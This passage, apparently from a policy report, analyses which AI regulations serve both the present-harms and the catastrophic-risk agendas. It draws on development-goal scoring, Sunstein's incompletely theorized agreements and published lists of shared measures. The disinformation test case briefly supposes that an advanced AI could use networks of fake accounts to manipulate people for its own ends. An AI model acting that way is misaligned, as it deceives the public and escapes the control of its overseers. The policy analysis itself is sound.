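AI laws can overlap in a similar way. Curl and Rozenshtein describe California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as largely similar. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, so a company that already complies with one may need to change little to comply with the other. Having both laws would still help if New York caught violations that California missed, but together they probably achieve much less than the sum of what each would achieve alone.

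Measures can also achieve more together than either does alone without strengthening each other. In the example above, two measures worth 4 and 3 achieve 5 together, which is more than either achieves alone but less than their sum of 7, so their interaction is negative. *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, reports that climate policy mixes that include carbon pricing or reduced fossil-fuel subsidies typically cut emissions more than mixes without them. That is a good reason to combine policies, but it doesn't show that the interaction between them is positive.

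To measure an interaction between two AI laws, researchers would need to observe places with neither law, with each law alone, and with both. US states might eventually provide this comparison for discrimination or fraud, but not for catastrophes that haven't happened, so any figure for the laws' effect on catastrophic risk will rest on argument.

### Design, enforcement and the choice of alternative

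Small changes to a measure can move it from one class to another. If the reporting duty applies only to frontier models, it won't cover most hiring software, and the measure may become independent. If it applies to every company and the agency publishes each report in full, people harmed by biased software can learn that others were harmed too, but criminals can also read how someone got a model to help with a weapon. The measure might then be conflicting. It might become synergistic again if the agency published summaries and kept dangerous technical details confidential.

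Weak or delayed enforcement can shrink both numbers towards zero. A reporting duty does very little if nobody at the agency reads the reports. Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024 but put off its provisions until at least June 2026, so for two years the law could reduce discrimination only through companies that prepared early. An analyst should therefore score a measure as officials are likely to enforce it, and add a separate score for full compliance if the two would differ greatly.

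A measure's class depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that, compared with no law, a modest reporting duty scores (3, 2) and a rival bill on dangerous models scores (1, 9). The reporting duty is synergistic compared with no law. Subtracting the rival bill's scores gives (3 − 1, 2 − 9), or (2, −7), so the duty is conflicting compared with that bill, even though it leaves nobody worse off than they are today. Supporters of a bill have a reason to compare it with no law, and opponents to compare it with something better. A bill should be compared with whatever would probably happen if it failed. For a national law that would displace state laws (preemption), that means the state laws that would otherwise remain in force.

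### How development researchers score interactions

Researchers who study sustainable development have practised this kind of sorting for about a decade. In 2015 the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger, providing clean energy and protecting the oceans. Governments that pursue them one at a time can easily damage one with another, for example by burning coal to bring electricity to more homes. Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck (2016), in *Map the interactions between Sustainable Development Goals*, proposed rating the influence of one goal on another on a seven-point scale:

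| Score | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Women can't participate fully in public life unless discrimination against them ends |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Electricity powers pumps for irrigation |
| +1 | Enabling | Electric light lets children do homework at night |
| 0 | Consistent | Education for all has no significant effect on ocean conservation |
| −1 | Constraining | Slowing climate change can limit the options for supplying energy |
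| −2 | Counteracting | Boosting consumption for growth makes it harder to reduce waste |
| −3 | Cancelling | Full protection of a nature reserve rules out public recreation there |

The scale can be applied to individual policies as well as goals. Raters would score each AI policy twice, once for present harms and once for catastrophic risks, so a measure might score (+2, −1). These scores give more information than the three classes because they distinguish conflicting measures that slightly limit the other agenda's options from those that make its aim impossible.

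Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck want raters to consider four further questions about an effect, namely whether it is reversible, whether it runs in both directions, how strong it is, and how certain it is. Reversibility is especially relevant here because a company can at least partly compensate a rejected borrower, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Two measures with the same score may therefore call for different levels of caution.

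Experience with the Sustainable Development Goals confirms that context can reverse a score. In the Nordic countries, the market for bioenergy has strengthened farming and forestry, although people widely assume that growing crops for fuel reduces the supply of food. *Mapping interactions between the sustainable development goals* (Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of marine protected areas, which can replenish fish stocks and so help coastal communities feed themselves, but can shut poor people out of their fishing grounds if badly managed. Effects can also change over time, as when better fishing gear reduces hunger at first but later exhausts the stock. *Situating Health Within the 2030 Agenda* marks access to modern energy with a warning sign because the effect on children's health may be positive or negative, depending on how a country expands access.

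The scores also depend heavily on which interactions people choose to examine. Nilsson and colleagues report that about 80% of 316 interactions in an international study were positive, and only one was "cancelling". But the experts had picked the interactions they considered important, which removed most of the neutral ones. A Swedish study that systematically compared 34 targets, in more than 1,000 pairs, rated over half of the pairs neutral and fewer than 5% negative. A list of AI measures chosen because they seemed to serve both agendas would be biased in the same way, probably more strongly.

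### What critics say about expert scores

*Uncovering SDG Interlinkages* (Fronza, Barbero Vignola and colleagues, 2023), a review for the European Commission's research service, calls the seven-point approach "hardly replicable" because teams of experts make subjective judgments that reflect their values and experience. Experts who share a background may also repeat the conventional wisdom of their field. This is a serious problem for AI policy, because a panel drawn only from ethics or only from safety could agree on a measure's class and still be wrong.

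Assubayeva and Marco (2024), in *Methodological approaches on synergies and trade-offs within the 2030 Agenda*, add that +1 and +2 mean different things to different raters, which makes average scores hard to interpret. They also object to counting. Most studies find more synergies than trade-offs, but a few strong trade-offs can outweigh many weak synergies. Four scores of +1 and two of −3 add up to −2, although the positive scores are twice as numerous. (Even that sum treats the steps on the scale as equal, which nobody has established.)

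In *A stakeholder group assessment of interactions*, a study of child health in Cambodia that used this method, participants scored the links between goals twice and then settled on a consensus. The study acknowledges that a different group, particularly one with people from private companies, might have scored them differently, and that the scores can't establish what causes what. The final scores also don't show how much the participants disagreed at first.

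Scoring by subjective judgment can be reasonably defended. *Linkages between the Sustainable Development Goals and health in Somalia* argues that such judgment is often essential for understanding complex systems, and that scoring brought together experts from sectors that seldom meet. Somalia had very little data for a statistical study, and the same is true of AI catastrophes. No other method is obviously better. *Handling a complex agenda* compares 30 methods of analysing interactions between the goals and finds none that is best overall, though methods based on argument are particularly useful for learning about effects. Khot, Warchold and Pradhan, in *Existing gaps in understanding Sustainable Development Goals interactions*, reviewed 272 articles and concluded that the field still needs new ways to study the causal mechanisms behind the interactions.

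Expert scores are most useful as a record of reasons. A panel on AI policy should include people from both fields, have them score each measure separately before they talk, and publish the spread of scores along with the assumptions behind them. If one rater gives a licensing rule +2 for catastrophic risk and another gives it −1, the reason they differ is the interesting result. They may disagree, for instance, about whether the regulator would be competent, which can be investigated.

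### A worked example

Neither side can work out what to campaign for from a classification alone, even a correct one. The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Three bills are under discussion. Compared with no law, their effects if they pass are:

- *Shared bill:* (10, 5)
- *Present-harms bill:* (20, 0)
- *Catastrophic-risk bill:* (0, 20)

The shared bill is synergistic, and the two specialised bills are independent. Each specialised bill has a 0.3 probability of passing, so if each side campaigns for its own, the expected result is (0.3 × 20, 0.3 × 20), or (6, 6).

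Now suppose the two sides drop their own bills and campaign together for the shared one, which raises its probability of passing to 0.6. The expected result is (0.6 × 10, 0.6 × 5), or (6, 3). The present-harms side can still expect 6, as it could before, but the catastrophic-risk side's expected result falls from 6 to 3. The catastrophic-risk side would be worse off even if the shared bill were certain to pass, because the result would then be (10, 5).

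Whether each side gains from the shared bill depends on how much more likely that bill is to pass than a specialised one. The present-harms side gains only if the shared bill is more than twice as likely to pass, because its own bill would do twice as much for it. The catastrophic-risk side gains only if the shared bill is more than four times as likely to pass. If the shared bill has a 0.6 probability of passing and a specialised bill has a 0.3 probability, the ratio is exactly two, so neither side gains.

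The coalition would be a better choice if the specialised bills were less likely to pass. Almost 150 of the US state AI bills of 2025, or roughly one in eight, became law, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. If each specialised bill had that chance, separate campaigns would yield (2.5, 2.5), and a shared bill with a 0.6 chance would be better for both sides. That average includes every bill introduced, however little support it had, so a well-organised campaign might do better. The shared bill's chance might also be much lower than 0.6.

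The catastrophic-risk side could also ask for changes to the shared bill. If the bill's chance of passing stayed at 0.6, that side would do better with the shared bill once its second number rose above 10. This gives it a definite target to negotiate for, though stronger provisions might lose votes.

### Opportunity cost is a separate question

The shared bill scores (10, 5) whether or not anyone abandons another bill to support it. The catastrophic-risk side loses because of the bill it gives up, and critics of lists of shared measures worry about this kind of opportunity cost. If the two sides could campaign for all three bills without lowering any bill's chances, and the bills didn't interact, the expected result would be (12, 9), which is better for both sides than either of the other plans. But campaigners have limited time and money, and legislators may feel that one AI law is enough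 for the year.

Van den Bergh and colleagues note that governments need money and staff to adopt, monitor and enforce each additional policy. They therefore see a case for keeping the number of policies down, which favours a measure that serves both aims. But they also cite the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a government with several separate objectives generally needs several policies. A measure that serves two aims may serve each less well than a measure designed for that aim alone.

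An analyst should therefore first report a measure's effects on present harms and catastrophic risks, and then separately report what it would cost and what else the same effort could achieve. A synergistic measure may not be the best choice for either side. In the invented example, each specialised bill, if it passed, would do more for its own side than the shared bill would.

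## How can people back the same measure for different reasons?

Legislators vote on the wording of a bill, not the reasons for it, so people who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still vote for the same rule. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, Sunstein (1994) argued that courts can work even when judges disagree about liberty, equality and the purpose of punishment, because the judges agree on who wins a case and on a narrow reason for it, and leave the larger theory open.

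People support laws protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have obligations to other species or to nature. Others want to keep ecosystems stable, and others hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine. They can all vote for the same law, but their reasons might later lead them to disagree. If chemists learned to make a plant's useful compound in a laboratory, someone who cared only about medicines would no longer have a reason to protect the plant.

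### What an agreement can leave out

To theorize a subject completely, a person would have to accept a general theory and every step that connects it to a conclusion. Sunstein thinks people rarely do this, and distinguishes three kinds of agreement by what they leave out:

- *A general principle without the cases.* People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. US legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving officials who had no part in the agreement to decide what those words require.
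- *A mid-level principle without the theory or the cases.* People agree that government may not discriminate by race, but have no shared theory of equality and disagree about affirmative action.
- *A particular outcome with a low-level reason.* People agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that it applies to a driver called Jones, though they have no shared theory of criminal punishment.

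People can accept a "low-level" reason while holding different large theories, or none. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Harvard Law Review, 1995), Sunstein is most interested in agreement on outcomes, because judges have to decide cases. He also advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular.

AI policy has agreements of all three kinds. "AI should be safe and fair" is a general principle, and "companies should answer for harms they could have foreseen" is a mid-level one. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days would be a particular outcome, and the low-level reason for it is that other companies can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. Of the three, only the reporting duty specifies what a company must do.

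Sunstein's best example of the method is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the number of crimes. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past, giving low-level reasons for particular departures. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that the commission couldn't rationalize the whole system because there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

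### How this differs from an overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls described a similar idea, which he called an overlapping consensus, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In such a consensus, people with different religious or moral outlooks endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. For example, a Catholic might believe in freedom of conscience because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist might believe in it because people should think for themselves.

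Sunstein and Rawls both want to explain how a divided society stays stable. Rawls is more interested in people who disagree about particulars but agree on abstractions, which they can then use for political purposes. Sunstein is more interested in agreement on particular cases among people who disagree about abstractions, though he acknowledges that both happen.

Rawls also asks for a deeper commitment, in which people in an overlapping consensus would keep to their shared principles even if their own group became strong enough to impose its views. He contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. An incompletely theorized agreement can involve that deeper commitment or be only a truce. If two groups support an audit law because each believes that audits are right, the agreement may survive a change in their relative power. If they support it only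 because neither can pass the bill it wants, either group may abandon the law if it gains power in an election.

### What Sunstein claims for such agreements

Sunstein claims seven advantages:

- People who disagree about principles can still make decisions, which keeps society stable.
- They can live together and show each other respect, because nobody has to attack another person's deepest convictions to settle a dispute.
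- They can take account of many values, whereas a single theory of free speech or property is usually too crude.
- Losing costs less. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has rejected their whole theory.
- Moral views can develop, because the law has not committed itself to a final theory.
- Busy people with limited abilities can manage it.
- Judges can treat past decisions as fixed, without having to make them all fit one theory.

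The argument is strongest for judges, who sit in groups, decide many cases quickly and have no democratic mandate to impose a philosophy. Sunstein thinks deep theories are allowed in democratic politics, and says they played a part in the Civil War, the New Deal and the women's movement. Unlike judges, AI campaigners don't have to follow precedent, and they are free to argue in public about whether AI might kill everyone.

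Several of the advantages carry over to AI policy. Legislators have little time, and the facts about AI change quickly enough that a law based on one theory of the danger could soon look foolish. Limiting how much the losing side gives up may be especially valuable. If a legislature requires audits without deciding whether talk of extinction is hype, neither side has lost the larger argument, and both can propose another bill the next year.

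### Dworkin's objection, and the cost of waiting

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *In Praise of Theory* (1997) that judges can't decide in advance to keep their reasoning shallow. When judges apply a principle, they imply that it fits with the rest of the law. Usually nobody challenges this, but if someone shows that the principle conflicts with another one the courts rely on, an honest judge has to look for a more general theory that can settle the conflict, a process Dworkin called "justificatory ascent". He also thought that analogies can't replace theory, because any two cases are alike in some ways and we need a theory to know which ways matter.

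Suppose people focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risks both support audits of hiring software, and someone asks whether the same rule should cover a general-purpose model. A person concerned with discrimination may say it depends on whether anyone uses the model to make decisions about people. A person concerned with catastrophes may say it depends on what the model can do, whoever uses it. They can't decide whether the two products are similar enough to share a rule without discussing what audits are for.

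Sunstein had already conceded part of this in his 1994 lectures. He accepted that reasoning by analogy requires some principle, though a low-level one, and that poor low-level reasoning may push people towards more ambitious theories. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often judges need deep theory. Dworkin's point is still a good warning for a coalition, because its members can't choose which awkward cases will come up.

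Yavar Bathaee (2007), in a comment also titled *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that when a court leaves the theory behind a decision open, it relies on later courts to respect what it decided. But precedent only weakly constrains a high court interpreting a constitution, so later judges may supply their own theory. Bathaee concludes that a court should define its holdings precisely instead of leaving that to later courts. Legislatures are even less constrained, since they can repeal earlier laws. A coalition that leaves the purpose of an AI law vague therefore has little protection against a later legislature or regulator reading a new purpose into it.

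Sunstein's later book *One Case at a Time* (1999) defends "minimalism", the practice of deciding no more than a case requires, partly because it can reduce both the work of reaching decisions and the harm from mistakes. But Sunstein accepts that a court can leave this work to later judges, while citizens and companies have to plan without knowing what the law will require. Waiting is more attractive when later decision-makers will know more, but less so when people need to make long-term plans.

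In three years, regulators will probably know much more about what AI models can do, which favours leaving some questions open. But a company building a data centre or training a model needs to know the rules before it spends the money.

### Stix and Maas apply the idea to AI

Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI problems should use incompletely theorized agreements to work together on policy. For this approach to apply, the underlying disagreement must look intractable, meaning nobody is likely to resolve it soon or there isn't time to argue it through. Both groups must also urgently need to deal with a practical problem they share.

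Some disagreements about AI seem to meet the first condition. For example, researchers see today's systems fail in unexpected ways, but they disagree about whether these failures are small versions of what would go wrong with much more advanced AI. Another experiment may not settle this, because the two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence and how much uncertainty is acceptable before acting.

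But Stix and Maas also argue that the differences between the groups are often exaggerated. They point out that near-term effects of AI, such as surveillance and job automation, can make society more vulnerable to later dangers, so people who care about those dangers have reason to care about the present. If so, some of the disagreement may be too easy to resolve to meet the first condition. The two positions are compatible if the theoretical dispute is deep but has few consequences for policy, and that would have to be checked for each policy.

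Their three historical cases (the nanotechnology feud, the Asilomar meeting and the campaign against missile defences) are meant to show why cooperation is worth the effort. The nanotechnology feud peaked in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. It gave the public a distorted picture of the field, and media coverage turned uncertain questions into a choice between irreconcilable camps. The biologists at Asilomar had worried about new infectious diseases and the ethics of reshaping life. The campaign against missile defences came after the Baruch Plan of 1946 had failed to bring nuclear weapons under international control. The campaigners succeeded partly by building links with US officials and Soviet scientists.

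Missile defence is the most useful of these precedents because its campaigners united around a definite policy. Asilomar is more ambiguous because the organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. That made agreement easier but postponed some of the hardest questions. The nanotechnology dispute shows that a public quarrel can be damaging, but it doesn't show that Drexler and Smalley could have agreed on a policy if they had been more polite.

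Stix and Maas suggest four policy areas for AI. They give separate reasons for each side in two of them, research norms and protection from opaque systems. On disinformation, they argue only that a society's ability to stay reliably informed matters from both perspectives. On military uses, they point to years of joint campaigning by activists, lawyers and organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. The table's reasons for disinformation and military uses are therefore illustrations.

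| Area | A present-harms reason | A catastrophic-risk reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norms for publishing research that people could misuse | Criminals may exploit it, or use it against vulnerable people | Openly developing advanced AI may be dangerous in the long run |
| International rules on military AI | Weapons may kill civilians with nobody accountable | Automated forces may escalate a war before leaders can stop it |
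| Protecting public debate from AI-made disinformation | People need reliable information to make decisions now | A misinformed society may handle a later crisis badly |
| Protecting people from opaque systems that steer their behaviour | Companies and officials can manipulate people without answering for it | One generation or group might fix its values in place indefinitely |

They also propose research that people could use whichever danger worries them more. Examples include whether publicly naming a company for selling a biased or unsafe product makes it fix the product, whether codes of ethics change what programmers do at work, and how regulators become captive to the companies they regulate.

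Stix and Maas expect joint proposals to reduce public confusion and give policymakers a more coherent message. They also expect the policies to last longer if they work whether or not AI becomes much more powerful. That depends on careful drafting. A rule about "automated accounts on social media" might still cover a much better AI system, while one that lists the products on sale in a given year would soon be out of date.

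### Three limits they concede

Agreement on a measure can be brittle when people back it for different reasons, because those who have never discussed their deeper reasons may not know which future question will divide them. The agreement can look solid until the first hard case and then collapse with little warning.

Another danger is that the two groups rush to agree on policy X and cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Stix and Maas admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the underlying debates are intractable, and that others may reject either assumption. They see these agreements as a stopgap and think deeper debate is still needed in the longer term.

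The groups may also agree only on vague principles. Stix and Maas distinguish a policy, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests, from a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI, which hardly commits anyone to anything. They call an agreement on such a principle a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it produces no action and also discourages people from discussing their differences. In Sunstein's terms, the groups would have agreed on a general principle when they needed to agree on a particular outcome. To avoid this, Stix and Maas propose tying every agreement to a concrete policy.

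These limits are in some tension with Stix and Maas's argument that the groups should unite soon, before the framing of AI policy hardens. If early choices are difficult to reverse, leaving important questions open is also more dangerous, since whoever interprets the first law may settle them for a long time.

### A test case: disinformation

To see how an agreement might break, suppose a bill requires large social media platforms to find and remove networks of AI-run accounts that pose as people. The two sides could support it for these reasons:

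- *Present harms:* the networks already spread scams, harass people and mislead voters.
- *Catastrophic risks:* a country needs a shared grasp of the facts to respond to a pandemic, a nuclear crisis or a warning that people are losing control of an AI system. A more advanced AI might also use such networks to manipulate people for its own ends.

Both sides can also accept a low-level reason, that people should be able to tell whether they are talking to a person, and the bill passes with support from both.

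Two years later, AI accounts have become so convincing that platforms can't detect them from their behaviour. The regulator proposes requiring everyone to show government ID before opening an account. Someone who supported the bill to prevent catastrophes may accept this, because they feared undetectable networks. Someone who supported it to reduce present harms may be appalled. The platforms would hold records linking people's names to their opinions, and a leak could expose dissidents, undocumented migrants and people hiding from violent partners.

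The low-level reason doesn't settle the dispute. If anything, it favours identity checks, which would make it easier to tell who is a person. So, as Dworkin would have predicted, the two sides have to discuss the sort of question they had avoided, namely how much privacy to give up for protection against a disaster that may never happen.

The division might not match the two camps exactly. Stix and Maas point out that a person worried about the long term may fear technology that lets one group impose its values forever. Records of everyone's opinions could help such a group, so that person has a catastrophic-risk reason to oppose the identity checks. Two of the four areas that Stix and Maas propose, public debate and freedom from manipulation, can therefore conflict in a single case.

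A coalition can also shrink without any disagreement. Suppose campaigners want to extend the law to fake sexual images that teenagers make of their classmates. The present-harms reason for the law fully applies to these images, but they have almost no bearing on catastrophic risk. People who backed the law to reduce catastrophic risk don't object to the extension, but they spend their time on something else, so the campaigners lose their help while still needing it.

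The drafters could have prepared for some of this by following Bathaee's advice to be precise. The bill could have barred platforms from demanding identity documents, or required a new vote before they could do so. An expiry date would have forced both sides to reconsider the law. But negotiating these clauses would have raised the argument about privacy at the start, and the bill might have failed. A coalition has to choose how much of its disagreement to address now and how much to leave for later, when its members may know more but also have less power to change the result.

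The same test is useful for other proposed common ground, including the measures Arnold and Toner recommend. However, coalitions over actual bills can form or break up for reasons unrelated to theory.

### Agreement is about support, and synergy is about effects

Sunstein warns that agreement is "no guarantee of a good outcome". Everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that forbids anyone under twenty from working, but the rule would be neither just nor efficient. Sunstein concedes that even the Sentencing Commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past sentences.

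In an incompletely theorized agreement, people support the same measure for different reasons. A measure is synergistic if it reduces both present harms and catastrophic risks, regardless of who supports it or why. The two are easy to confuse because such an agreement implies synergy under some conditions. Suppose one side supports a bill because it expects the bill to reduce present harms, and the other because it expects the bill to reduce catastrophic risks. If both are right, and both compare the bill with the same alternative, the bill scores (+, +) and is synergistic by definition.

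But both sides have to be right. If each had an 80% chance of being right about its own claim, and their mistakes were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Their mistakes may not be independent, since both sides might assume that platforms will obey the law and that the regulator will have enough staff. If either assumption is false, both sides will be wrong, and no one could have known this from the number of supporters.

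People can also agree on a measure that helps neither agenda. For example, a law might require every AI company to publish a statement of its ethical principles. One side supports it because they hope it will expose discrimination, and the other because they hope it will make companies think about disasters. If the companies publish their statements and carry on as before, the law scores (0, 0). It might even do harm if legislators then felt they had dealt with AI.

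Sometimes supporters compare the measure with different alternatives. One group may support a weak national law because they think it is better than no law, while another supports it because it would replace a state law they dislike. Each may be right about its own comparison, but their joint support doesn't show that the law is synergistic compared with either alternative.

In a bargain, one side might accept a chapter on biological weapons in return for a chapter on deepfakes, without thinking that the other side's chapter does any good. The bill could still reduce both sets of harms, but if the chapters are independent, a later legislature could repeal one and keep the other. An incompletely theorized agreement is less vulnerable to this because both sides want the same provision.

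People can also oppose a measure that helps both agendas. The modest reporting duty, for example, scored (3, 2) compared with no law. A campaigner against discrimination might oppose it because a large AI company they distrust drafted it. A campaigner against catastrophic risks might oppose it because the rival bill on dangerous models scored (1, 9) and the legislature will pass only one. The first campaigner may be wrong about the duty's effects, and the second may be right to hold out for the rival bill, but the duty is synergistic compared with no law even if both oppose it.

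## Which measures are said to serve both agendas, and do the reasons hold?

Several groups have listed measures they think people on both sides could support, usually with a reason for each. Those reasons are claims about what a measure would do, so readers can check them.

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* is a single page from 2023. The center works on large-scale risks, but it took two of its three measures from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on present harms, and the third from the European Union's draft AI Act:

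- *Liability:* companies that develop general-purpose models should not be able to use a disclaimer to leave their customers responsible for any harm. Liability could provide redress for misinformation and biased algorithms, and would push companies to think about safety early.
- *Scrutiny through the product cycle:* regulators should examine how developers collect data and design a model, as well as how people later use it. This might reduce bias, and might also stop developers from accidentally giving an AI system the wrong goal.
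- *Human oversight:* a person should be able to override a high-risk system. That person might catch a biased decision, or switch off a dangerous system before it does any harm.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, proposed six measures: public-sector expertise, measurement science (better ways of testing AI systems), third-party audits, incident tracking, disclosure by developers of high-stakes AI, and clear liability. They worried that technology lobbyists were gaining influence in Washington while the two camps fought each other. They hoped each camp would back the measures for its own reasons, which would be an incompletely theorized agreement, though they don't use the term. Their measures are more specific than Stix and Maas's four policy areas.

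*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), recommends government screening of models before release, liability for harm, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red teaming can expose both toxic output and how much dangerous information a model contains.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) list 15 measures they call "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without first deciding which risks matter most. Nine only require developers to document something, such as their security measures or how much computing power they use. Casper and colleagues argue that a shortage of evidence about AI's risks is a reason to adopt such rules, because the rules would produce evidence.

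Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) is a joint essay by people who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and people who expect changes as gradual as those that followed electricity. They disagree about the pace of AI rather than about ethics and safety, but many of the policies they agree on are also the ones said to serve both agendas. The most recent list is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a long set of principles. Its signatories agree with the "spirit" of those principles.

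In the table below, "partly" means a list includes only a narrower or related measure. For example, Casper and colleagues don't propose a liability rule, but they would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

| Measure | Center for AI Safety | Arnold and Toner | Tokson and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Asterisk | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
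| Liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
| Disclosure | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrutiny through the product cycle | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Third-party audits | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Incident tracking | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Human oversight | Yes | – | – | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Public-sector expertise | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
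| Measurement science | – | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| Whistleblower protection | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Labels on AI-made content | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Liability, disclosure, product-cycle scrutiny and audits each appear in five of the six lists, at least in part, and no measure appears in all six. The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists aren't independent. Arnold and Toner worked at CSET, for example, and the Asterisk essay grew out of a workshop CSET hosted. People can also support the same broad measure but disagree about what it should cover. At a meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, participants broadly agreed on goals such as transparency but not on which harms should come first.

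### Public-sector expertise

Arnold and Toner want the US government to pay technical staff more, hire them faster and fund the relevant agencies properly. A regulator who doesn't understand a product has to rely on the company selling it to explain what it does.

An agency can reduce present harms by hiring people who can examine software. If they discover, for example, that a program wrongly refuses benefits to disabled claimants, the agency can use its legal powers to make the operator fix it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing authorities could deal with some of the problems that reports of AI harm reveal, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. In such cases, the agency may lack staff rather than legal powers.

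The same hiring could also lower catastrophic risk if government experts test a frontier model, recognize a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and convince someone with authority to act before an attacker exploits it. Leading AI researchers quoted by Common Dreams say that national institutions need "strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly".

Both paths are plausible, but the evidence mostly shows that government needs expertise, not that expertise works. Arnold and Toner describe federal agencies in 2024 as typically underfunded and short of people who understood AI, but give no case in which hiring such people prevented a harm. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, published in 2026, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer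 within hours. The article presents this as a symptom of institutions falling behind the technology. The episode shows that a government can act on a frontier model very quickly, but the case for expertise depends on whether the officials understood the models well enough to make the right decision, which is a separate question.

The two agendas also need different experts. Someone looking for bias in benefits software needs to know statistics and discrimination law, whereas someone judging whether a model could help make a virus needs to know biology and probably needs a security clearance. Both would need to know something about how developers train and test models, but a government can easily pay for one and not the other. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom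 of speech. An institute with that remit may still be an independent measure, however well it does its job.

Public-sector expertise serves both agendas if the staff work on present harms and catastrophic risks, and if someone with legal power listens to them. If no one with legal power listens, even an excellent team might achieve nothing for either agenda.

### Measurement science

AI developers publish many test scores, but Arnold and Toner consider the methods behind them rudimentary by the standards of other sciences. Few measures are agreed on, so a marketing department can choose the results that look best. Red teams find individual failures but seldom produce numbers that another team could replicate.

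Bad measurement already hurts people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A better test would have had to reproduce hospital conditions, and a hospital that saw the results could have refused to buy the tool or told its doctors not to rely on it.

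That is fairly good evidence for the first half of the present-harms path, that a poor test leads to a harmful product. The second half, that a better test leads to a better decision, still depends on the buyer. Some harms are also harder to measure. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can train a language model not to insult a demographic group and still leave subtler biases in how it describes the group's members, so a company that tests only for insults will wrongly think it has solved the problem.

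Testing is meant to reduce catastrophic risk by detecting dangerous abilities, which can lead to a decision to add safeguards or withhold the model. These tests are harder to validate than tests for present harms because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. A good safety record is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Testers have to measure something that would come before a disaster, such as whether a model gives novices useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and then argue that it predicts the disaster.

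Still, the two fields share some faults. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, and used a language model to sort the papers' arguments into 15 themes. The most common theme, that claims about safety need better evidence, appeared in about 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. They did not check this sorting against an independent reader's. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, may appear to detect whether a statement is true when it is detecting a word such as "not".

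Casper and colleagues describe another fault of this kind. A systematic study found that many benchmarks meant to assess whether a model is harmless mostly reflect its general capability. A developer could therefore get a better "safety" score just by building a more powerful model. Fixing such a test would help both a regulator worried about toxic output and one worried about weapons.

The tests would often differ, because ethics researchers mostly want to know whether outcomes are fair, and safety researchers whether a model is robust, easy to misuse or hard to control. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organization that will work on both kinds of question. It will measure specific benefits and harms, as well as progress towards AI that automates AI research. They distrust tasks with easily checked answers as a measure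 of that progress. In their own trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. That trial could not show whether a hiring tool is fair, which would take a separate audit.

Public money for measurement science is likely to serve both agendas if it pays for shared methods, such as checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure. If it pays only for tests of what models know about biological weapons, it serves the catastrophic-risk agenda.

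### Human oversight

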